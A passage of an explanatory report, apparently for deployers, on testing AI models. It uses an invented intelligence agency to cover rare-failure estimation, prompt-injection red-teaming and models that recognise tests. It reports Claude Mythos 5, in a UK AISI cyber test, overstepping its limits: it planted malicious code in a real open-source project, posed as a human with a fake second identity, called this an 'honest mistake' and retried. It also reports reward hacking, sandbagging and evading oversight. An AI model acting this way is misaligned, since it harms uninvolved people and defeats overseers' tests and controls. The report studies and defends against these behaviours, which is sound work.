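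The method did worse on real user prompts marked as toxic, which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

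They say the method's accuracy depends on two assumptions, that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test set includes the kinds of request that turn out worst. If only one request in a million involves a cropped cable and a revoked clearance, a test of 1,000 requests probably contains none, and its ten highest scores give no information about that combination. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 in their two main experiments, but few deployers can retrain the model they buy.

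Importance sampling makes rare failures common enough to count. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the altered model and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original was to produce it. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the original once in 100,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and in general they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting.

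Their results also show that testing one answer per request can mislead. When they took only its most likely response, Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to 1 per cent of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 27 per cent of them.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared a model before and after safety training, then reversed the change that training had made and kept going past the original model until the failure was common. From about 1,000 graded answers, they estimated failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates from direct counting, a much smaller error than in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. The failures were narrow, though. In the main example, a small model wrote a line of code that could leak a password-like secret through the time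 it took to run, and a program could detect the mistake.

Any method that alters the model can miss some kinds of failure. A reader raised this objection to *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a LessWrong post about a technique that mixes a model with a less safe version. Suppose the original sometimes insults people with "numbskull" and sometimes with "buffoon", but the less safe version uses only "numbskull". The mixture will show more of one insult and none of the other, and the estimate will be too low. Reichherzer and colleagues had a similar problem with longer pieces of code, where failures took several forms and the altered model did not always reproduce them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this problem by sampling only the original model. They pause its answers partway through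 and spend more of the sampling budget on continuing those that look most likely to end badly.

For a deployer, an estimate that is too low does more damage than one that is too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) therefore proposes a way of scoring methods for estimating rare events that can penalise underestimates more heavily. A deployer comparing methods should check how often each one was too low, as well as its average error.

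The agency can use this work to decide where to look, but it cannot yet replace the 30,000 tasks. Most of the methods need the model's weights or its full word probabilities, which a developer of a closed model may not share. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the risk of one request at a time, whereas the agency's limit applies to the average over all the requests its analysts make. The experiments also tested models alone, and a leak that begins with an outdated clearance list would not show up in any model's word probabilities.

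### Requests outside the sample

All these figures apply only to requests like the ones in the test. In the earlier example, the overall leak rate was 0.9 in 10,000 when partner drafts made up 1 per cent of the work. If a crisis raised their share to 5 per cent, the rate would rise to 2.9 in 10,000, nearly three times the limit, with no change to the assistant. The agency can prepare by measuring each kind of task separately and recalculating the overall rate for the mixes of tasks it might face in an emergency.

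Angell and colleagues found that rephrasing a request, even with no intention of attacking the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. These differences partly average out across thousands of analysts, but an attacker can keep rewording a planted document until one version works. Completing 30,000 ordinary tasks without a failure gives no upper bound on how often that version would succeed.

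## Red-teaming against people who want the system to fail

All 30,000 ordinary tasks in the invented agency's test come from people who want the assistant to work, so red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the assistant fail, needs its own plan.

### How a document can give orders

Much of what the assistant reads comes from outside the agency, including foreign news, intercepted messages and reports from partners. Adversaries can hide instructions for the model in such material, a technique called prompt injection. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) traces this vulnerability to the way language models receive text. The software joins an analyst's request and the documents for it into a single stream, with markers showing where each part begins. Developers train models to follow instructions only from the right part, but this is a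 learned tendency that no fixed rule enforces.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service publishes a shipping report with a hidden instruction to list related files. An analyst asks a model to summarise the week's shipping news for a partner agency, and the search tool retrieves that report along with some restricted ones. If the model follows the instruction, the summary will name files that the partner should not know exist. The analyst asked for nothing improper and may never see the instruction.

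Microsoft had to repair a flaw of this kind, called EchoLeak, in its office assistant 365 Copilot. A specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*).

The 30,000 tasks from honest users probably include no documents written to manipulate the assistant, in which case they provide no evidence about how it handles prompt injection.

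### Who attacks, and what they can reach

A red team first needs an attacker model, a description of who the attackers are, what they can access, what they know and what they want. Without one, testers tend to give themselves whatever access is convenient, and nobody can tell whether a successful attack matters.

Two recent examples show how specific this has to be. OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red, which Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe in *GPT-Red*. It could alter one search result or a few unimportant files, usually saw the user's latest message, and could try its attacks on the target a limited number of times. It could not touch privileged files. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, let attackers see the whole conversation and told them exactly which action to cause. They acknowledge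 that real attackers seldom know so much, and treat their results as an upper bound for attacks that unfold in one turn. (The bound does not cover attacks spread over several exchanges, or better attackers.)

The invented agency has to consider three attackers, apart from a supplier who plants a backdoor. A foreign service can put documents where the assistant will find them, but sees no replies. A corrupt official at a partner agency can send reports through a trusted channel and receives some of the finished drafts, which show which attempts worked. A disloyal analyst uses the assistant directly and sees every answer.

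Their aims differ too. All three may want secrets, but the foreign service may prefer to change what the agency believes. Rescorla mentions 18 scientific papers with hidden instructions telling AI reviewers to rate them favourably. A planted report could similarly lead the assistant to describe a good source as unreliable. Nothing leaks in this kind of attack, so the agency's table of claims has no row for it, and the agency has to add one.

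Testers should define a successful attack clearly enough to leave little room for dispute afterwards. For leaks, they can reuse the planted code names from the ordinary tests and count an attack as successful if one reaches an uncleared reader. For distorted assessments, senior analysts can compare drafts written with and without the planted document, without knowing which is which. Dziemian and colleagues usually also required the agent's final answer to conceal the attack. The agency should count a leak whether or not it is concealed, but report the concealed ones separately, since an analyst reading the draft has little chance of catching them.

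### People and programs as attackers

The largest early test with human attackers ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan, a company that hosts contests in breaking AI models, organised it with UK AISI. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked 22 models, whose names were hidden, in 44 simulated jobs that gave the model tools to use and rules to follow. Some attackers messaged the model directly, while others hid instructions in data it would read. An automated judge ruled on each claimed success, and entrants could appeal to human experts.

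They made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded over 62,000 times, breaking every model repeatedly. Instructions hidden in data worked 27.1 per cent of the time, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct attacks. For breaches of confidentiality, the category closest to the agency's leaks, the rates were 29.8 and 7.8 per cent.

These percentages depend heavily on the denominator. For the same month of attacks, dividing all successes by all attempts gives about 3.4 per cent, but the paper reports an overall rate of 12.7 per cent because it divides by user sessions.

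The follow-up by Dziemian and colleagues used newer models and only hidden instructions. In 41 scenarios, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The attack success rate, here the share of attempts that achieved their aim, ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

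A deployer can use such results to choose between models. Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But the contest does not include the deployer's own filters and permissions, and attackers can use it to practise. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, though not the other way round. A foreign service without access to the agency's assistant could rehearse on a public model from the same developer.

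On scenarios from the follow-up contest, the attack program GPT-Red found more working attacks than people had. A program can also repeat thousands of attempts overnight. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual work as slow, costly and inconsistent in coverage. People are still better placed to notice that the clearance list updates at midnight, or that a partner's reports skip a filter. The agency should use people to look for new routes into the system and programs to measure how often each route works.

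Automated attackers can inflate their results. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large number of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times. A report of 4,000 successes could describe only three weaknesses, and fixing one of them could cut the count to 400. The agency should group successes by cause before it compares two rounds of testing, or it may overestimate how much the system has improved.

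### What new and repeated attacks change

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) shows that old attacks are a poor test of a new model. CAISI tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated offices, banks and other workplaces from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the three other workplaces, so an attacker would not have needed to know the victim's setting in detail.

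In a second experiment, CAISI tested attacks with five aims, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent with one attempt at each aim and 80 per cent with 25. Because the model's answers vary, an attacker who fails at first may succeed just by trying again.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

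1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The calculation behind the agency's clean runs also applies to an attacker's repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 1 per cent, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95 per cent chance in 300. An attack success rate therefore means little unless we know how many attempts the attacker gets.

Real attempts are not independent, and the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. At 57 per cent per attempt, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always succeed, yet CAISI's average success rate after 25 attempts was only 80 per cent. The 57 per cent was an average over aims that differed greatly in difficulty, and repeating an attack helps little when the model nearly always resists it. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. When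 the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1 per cent. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Anyone quoting a rate for Opus 4.6 therefore has to name both the setting and the number of attempts.

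Adaptive attackers, who learn from each failure, can succeed more often than the formula predicts. They might find that the model ignores one kind of wording but partly follows another, and build on the second. When Wallace and colleagues gave both kinds of attacker the same number of tries, the one that saw its earlier results succeeded more often than the one making separate attempts. For illustration, suppose the chance of success starts at 1 per cent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure. The attacker then has a 99.8 per cent chance of succeeding within 100 attempts, compared with 63 per cent if the chance stayed at 1 per cent.

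As this arithmetic shows, the agency's own limit of fewer than 1 success in 100 attacks is flawed because it does not define an attack. If an attack is one document, an assistant that fails 0.9 per cent of the time passes, yet a foreign service that plants 100 such documents would have about a 60 per cent chance of at least one success. The agency should define an attack as a campaign of up to 300 attempts at one aim, by an attacker who may learn between attempts. Keeping the success rate of such campaigns below 1 in 100 would require a rate of about 1 in 30,000 per attempt, even if the attempts were independent.

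### The strongest test of 2026

By autumn 2026, human attackers were succeeding much less often. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from Gray Swan's contests worked less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Google DeepMind team asked whether developers had solved the problem or the attackers were too weak.

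The test used 100 scenarios in which a model did an ordinary job with software tools, such as booking a tutor. The attacker planted text meant to make the model use an unrelated tool, such as one that records someone's vital signs. An attack counted only if the model used the intended tool with almost exactly the intended details. The attacker was 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and could see one another's best results. Each agent had 20 tries per scenario, for a total of 320.

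The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which each model resisted the strongest attacker, a group of agents running on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Resisted the first 150 tries | Resisted all 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 1 | 1 |
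| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon held out in all 100 scenarios when three weaker Gemini models attacked it with 150 tries each, so a tester who stopped there would have reported an attack success rate of zero. A stronger attacker broke 13 scenarios with the same number of tries and 34 with roughly twice as many.

The results probably overstate the risk to a well-defended system in some ways. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's safety filters and other defences outside the model. Their attackers received a score after every try, which an outsider attacking a closed network would not get. The attackers' aims were also harmless, so a model had less reason to refuse than if the planted text had asked it to steal files. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless aims to separate resistance to planted instructions from knowledge of what is dangerous, and they point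 out that an attacker could combine harmless steps into a harmful act. At the invented agency, for example, copying a paragraph into a summary is harmless in itself but can cause a leak.

A smaller trial tested Gemini 3.6 Flash, which had done badly in the main test, with Google's defences on. A related attacker running on GLM-5.3 had 25 tries at each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios and succeeded in 6. The defences may explain much of the better result, but the trial cannot show how much because the scenarios, the attacker and the number of tries also differed from the main test.

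### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack shows that one attacker, with certain access and a certain number of tries, did not find a way in. How much this tells a deployer about the system's security depends on how skilled the attacker was. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* notes that, in the company's own automated testing, weak attacks reveal little about a system's vulnerability.

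In *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026), two established automated attackers scored 0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. With better training, an attacker built on a small open-weight model succeeded within ten tries in 93.8 per cent of cases against Luna and 45.0 per cent against Terra. It also succeeded in 47.3 per cent of cases against GPT-6 Luna, a model it had never trained on. The two GPT-5.6 models were the same in both tests, so the zeros reflected the limits of the established attackers.

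An attack may fail because the test run ended too early. In *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, 19.6 per cent of attacks succeeded on average, but only 3.2 per cent succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper warns against reading the low rate as robustness, because a cost cap had cut the model's runs short.

The agency can test how well its red team finds weaknesses, much as it tests its graders. Before the exercise, engineers put five known weaknesses into a copy of the system without telling the red team. If the team finds only one, its failure to break the real system is weak evidence that the system is secure. Finding all five would make that evidence stronger, although real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

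A second check estimates how many weaknesses remain by using two teams that do not talk to each other. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it probably found about half of the total, which would be near 20. The teams have found 16 between them, leaving about 4 undiscovered. Biologists estimate fish populations this way, but for a red team the estimate is usually too low, because both teams find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones.

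### Limiting the damage or relying on the model

Rescorla describes the best current practice as assuming that the model will misbehave and limiting the damage it can do. Nobody knows how to defend a model completely against prompt injection, and Rescorla cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that this may be impossible with present designs. On this view, the agency should spend less effort measuring how often attacks succeed and more on ensuring that the model has no sensitive information to leak when they do.

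Some protections are rules enforced outside the model. One keeps the search tool from passing the model files that a partner isn't allowed to see, so even a more skilled attacker can't make the model reveal them. Another stops the assistant from sending messages or opening web addresses without a person's approval, so a planted instruction alone can't get information out.

The opposing case is that measured robustness has improved enough to rely on. Contest attacks that once broke every model now rarely work on the best ones. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and Wallace and colleagues expect attackers and defenders to keep making each other stronger. No security measure is perfect, and if fooling the assistant takes months of skilled work, a foreign service may find it cheaper to bribe a clerk. Strict limits also make an assistant less useful, since one that can never read foreign news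 alongside secret reports cannot help with much of an analyst's job.

The developers with the best results do not make so strong a claim. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", and Kurakin and colleagues conclude that hardening the model may not be enough without other layers of defence. Timing also favours the attacker, because the agency freezes its version for months of testing and use, while a foreign service can attack it with a newly released model. In the Google DeepMind tests, the model that best resisted attacks was also the most effective attacker.

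To prevent leaks, the agency should assume that the model will be fooled. It can let the assistant combine outside documents with secret ones when the reader is cleared for everything in the session and nothing can leave without approval. Distorted assessments are harder to prevent. Rescorla notes that limiting damage does not stop an attack that only changes the model's judgement, because the output goes to the right reader through the right channel. The agency has to depend partly on the model's resistance to such attacks and partly on analysts who open the original sources.

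### The agency's red-team plan

The agency and all the figures in its plan are invented. The plan takes 60 working days, and the red team works on the copy of the system that the testers built.

| Attacker | Played by | Budget | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign service that plants documents and sees no replies | An automated attacker that has practised on a public version of the model | 300 campaigns of up to 300 attempts each | A planted code name reaches an uncleared reader or an outside address |
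| Partner official who receives drafts | Two separate teams of three cleared specialists | 30 working days | A code name appears in a draft released to the partner |
| Disloyal analyst | Two former analysts with ordinary accounts | 20 working days | They obtain a file above their clearance, or keep a search out of the log |
| Foreign service that wants a false assessment | The specialists write the documents; ordinary analysts use the assistant | 100 reports, half with a planted document | The analyst signs the false conclusion |
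| A model that is already fooled | A script that takes the model's place and obeys every planted instruction | Every combination of marking, reader and outgoing channel | Any restricted text gets out |

The test in the last row checks the limits on damage without anyone having to fool the model first. Its result does not depend on the attackers' skill, and it stays valid when the agency changes models if the rules and permissions stay the same.

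The figure of 300 campaigns comes from the agency's limit. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 campaigns succeed requires 299 campaigns without a success. If even one of the 300 succeeds, the test cannot show at that confidence that the rate is below the limit.

The first 45 days are for attacks, and the last 15 are for testing repairs. Engineers fix the cause of each successful attack. The red team then repeats the old attacks, and a team that has not seen the repair tries new ones. If the repair changes how the assistant handles documents, the 300 campaigns start again, and the release date moves.

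The agency writes down in advance which results will stop the rollout:

- Any test exposes a human source to an uncleared reader.
- The script gets restricted text out. The fault then lies in a rule, and engineers can find and correct it.
- Any of the 300 campaigns succeeds.
- Either specialist team gets a code name into a released draft, and new attacks still work after the repair.
- A former analyst obtains a forbidden file or hides a search.
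- Analysts sign the false conclusion in more than 2 of the 50 reports with a planted document. The agency may then release the assistant for searches alone, without drafting.
- The red team finds fewer than four of the five planted weaknesses. This says nothing against the assistant, but it voids the clean results, and the agency has to find better attackers before it can use them.

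## Testing for behaviour that changes when the model thinks it is being tested

Red-teaming tests whether outsiders can make the assistant fail. But the model can also cause failures without an attacker if training has given it aims that its deployer does not share. If such a model can distinguish tests from real work, it may pass all 30,000 ordinary tasks and resist all 300 attack campaigns, then behave differently once analysts rely on it.

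### How training can produce the wrong aims

Developers now get much of their models' skill from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a person or program grades the attempt, and training strengthens whatever earned a high grade. The grade only approximates what the developer wants. CNAS describes a robotic arm that researchers trained to grasp objects, using feedback from people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp. A model trained to write intelligence assessments could learn to look rigorous, for example by attaching a reference to every judgement whether or not the reference supports it.

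CNAS cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat for rewards also became more inclined to deceive and to sabotage work elsewhere. After standard safety training, the models behaved well on prompts resembling that training but remained misaligned on other tasks. A deployer whose tests resembled the safety training would have seen only the good behaviour.

A model's grader and its users usually want the same thing, so it is hard to tell which of them the model is serving. A researcher could test this by teaching the model that the two want different things, then checking whose preference it follows. For example, if the model believed that its grader liked long answers and its users liked short ones, the length of its answers would show whom it was trying to please. Repeating the experiment on versions from successive stages of training would show whether reinforcement learning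 strengthens the tendency to favour the grader.

A model that worked to please its grader would behave best when it expected to be graded, so even the possibility that a model does this is a reason for deployers to be wary of good test results. CNAS adds that more reinforcement learning seems to make models much more aware that they may be undergoing a test.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. CNAS reports that on some tests for misalignment, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) indicated over 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.

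A model that recognises a test and behaves well might have behaved just as well without recognising it. To check this, Anthropic inhibited internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5, and the model became more prone to misbehave. Some of its good behaviour therefore probably depended on recognising the test, although inhibiting part of a model can also disturb other aspects of its behaviour.

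Anthropic has since begun looking for awareness of being tested that a model does not put into words. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings link the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 6 or more. Among earlier models, the figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. These figures cannot be compared with Sonnet 4.5's 80 per cent, which came from a different measure on different tests.

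The post criticises Anthropic's system card for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, test awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Deployers need that estimate because the 43 per cent awareness figure is harmless if the model behaves identically whether or not it suspects a test.

Suppose the invented agency's assistant recognises 43 per cent of its test tasks as tests and is always careful on those. (The share is borrowed from Anthropic's audits, and the true one for routine searches could be far lower.) Then only 17,100 of the 30,000 clean tasks are evidence about ordinary use, and they support an upper limit on the leak rate of about 1 in 5,700. The agency would need about 52,600 clean tasks to support its own limit. Even these figures are too optimistic if the tasks that look most like tests contain the most tempting secrets, because the remaining tasks would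 be the easy ones.

### UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

The best-documented case of a model misjudging whether its situation was real began in July 2026, when UK AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Each model had to find a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers deliberately left internet access on so that the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both choices were common practice, because the aim was to measure the most a model could do.

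In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then noticed that a machine in the simulated network contacted GitHub and decided to plant malicious code in a project there, expecting the machine to download it. The project belonged to real developers who had nothing to do with the test.

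Mythos 5 opened an account, submitted the malicious code as a proposed change and emailed the project's maintainers while posing as a human user. An outside developer ran other code from the model in a sealed environment and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. The model created a second identity to vouch for the change. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it also called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer refused, and the run ended when the model used up its token allowance. UK AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

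The faulty instructions explain only some of the overstepping. UK AISI notes that in some runs the model overstepped even when it had what it needed to solve the challenge as intended. The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. The figure of 9 runs in 43 is therefore not a failure rate from 43 independent trials.

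Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the company had not seen such manipulation of real people in any earlier incident or internal test. In September, Anthropic had disclosed a case in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software index. It judged the overreach itself slightly less severe this time because the model had tried permitted methods first. Anthropic also said that the normal safeguards on Fable 5, its general-release version, would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

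### Replaying the attack

UK AISI and Anthropic each wanted to know whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken the maintainers for part of the exercise. They restarted the recorded run from chosen points, changed what the model knew, and simulated its tools' responses so that nothing reached the internet.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes UK AISI's version of this test. On long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. For each edited summary, they separately asked the model about the situation and let it carry on working.

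With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample the researchers observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Asking a model what it considers acceptable is therefore a poor substitute for observing what it does. Five other models also attacked frequently when they said an attack would harm real people, although the gap between their answers and their actions was less clear for three of them when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

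Mythos 5 often had bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that he was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They see this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", probably driven by a tendency to finish the task, but they lack the information about training that could confirm it.

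Timing mattered in Anthropic's replays. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points, but in 13 per cent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped of its own accord in only 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, quotes the company's "momentum" hypothesis, that the model treats its own notes and earlier actions as a sign that its course is approved.

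The two sets of replays are consistent if considering harm affects the model's behaviour mainly before it has settled on a plan. UK AISI intervened late, when the code was ready to submit. For the invented agency, this suggests putting limits in the assistant's instructions from the start and ending a session that goes wrong, rather than adding a warning halfway through and letting the session continue.

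### Whether newer models improved

In Anthropic's replays, newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, began the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. But these models were continuing another model's work, which may have affected their behaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how common the behaviour was. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the explanation that usually appeared in its reasoning when it did not try.

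| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
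| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because the attack was out of bounds, which is what a deployer wants to see. But the newer Anthropic models also recognised that the exercise was a test of alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs.

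The fall from 60 per cent to almost nothing has two possible explanations, and both could be true. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were careful because they suspected a test. Testers could try to separate the two by suppressing Opus 5.5's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and running the challenges again. Until someone publishes a result like that, a deployer should not treat the lower rate as an estimate of how the newer models would behave in real work.

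Awareness of testing can also make a test overstate the danger, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things that it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32 per cent figure is therefore hard to interpret, and the researchers left the model out of their replays. They still recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence when a model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said that a real person was simulated, and some models have said they were in a simulation during ordinary use.

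### Keeping a test from causing harm

UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it soon enough. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the security team did not notice unusual data leaving a test machine until 28 July. It then ended every run within an hour. The team found the problem through general network monitoring, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. "You just don't test without monitoring," Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research defended the experiment as reasonable practice but agreed that test-specific monitoring should have been running from the start.

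Instructions to the model do not secure a test environment either. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which an outside partner told Claude during testing that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. UK AISI has committed to running such evaluations without internet access until it has stronger controls. It has also searched about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

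The invented agency can apply this with little effort. Before each round of tests, an engineer should try to reach an outside address from the test machine and confirm that the attempt fails. Someone should also try to complete every task by the permitted route, to find any that faulty instructions have made impossible.

But a sealed test is easier to recognise. Simulated websites and mailboxes have small flaws that a capable model may notice, as GPT-6 Astra apparently did. The agency has an advantage over UK AISI here because its assistant will also work on a closed network in real use, so the assistant cannot tell from the lack of an internet connection that it is being tested.

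### What each method can show

Realistic scenarios let testers create situations that are rare in ordinary work but serious when they occur. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, UK AISI uses them to simulate models working inside AI companies. These scenarios can show that a model is capable of making a bad choice, but not how often it will make one in ordinary work, because the testers decided how often the opportunity arose.

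**Replaying real tasks** removes some of that artificiality, since the documents and requests came from real work. Testers can also change one fact at a time and see what difference it makes. The method is weakest after the restart, because a program has to invent the outside world's responses.

Comparing a system's behaviour in testing and in deployment is the only method that draws on real use. The system must already be in limited use, and the comparison can mislead if the real tasks differ from the test tasks. If analysts make harder requests than the testers did, for example, the assistant may look worse in use even though its behaviour has not changed.

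**The model's written reasoning**, the working that many models produce before they answer, let UK AISI reconstruct what Mythos 5 was doing, but it is far from a complete record. Models mentioned possible harm to real people in 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which they carried on with the attack, depending on the model. A monitor looking for an open admission of possible harm would have missed the rest. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look legitimate.

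CNAS warns that training a model to stop expressing bad intentions may only hide them. An agency that refuses to buy any model whose reasoning contains an alarming sentence gives developers a motive to train models this way.

**Examining a model's internals** can detect awareness of being tested that the model never writes down, and suppressing that awareness can show whether it changes the model's behaviour. The readings still need interpretation, and the experiments need access that developers rarely give customers. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that outside evaluators need this access because evaluation awareness undermines assessments based on behaviour alone. The argument is reasonable, though Apollo tests models commercially and would benefit from the access.

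### Apollo's proposal for national security agencies

Apollo had already set out what agencies should test. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) concentrates on scheming, in which a model pursues misaligned goals while hiding its abilities or aims. It asks agencies to check at least whether a model tries to do any of the following:

- disable the means of overseeing it
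- copy what it believes are its own weights to another machine
- perform badly on purpose
- sabotage a task or system
- pass information to others without telling the user
- exploit a flaw in how its work is scored
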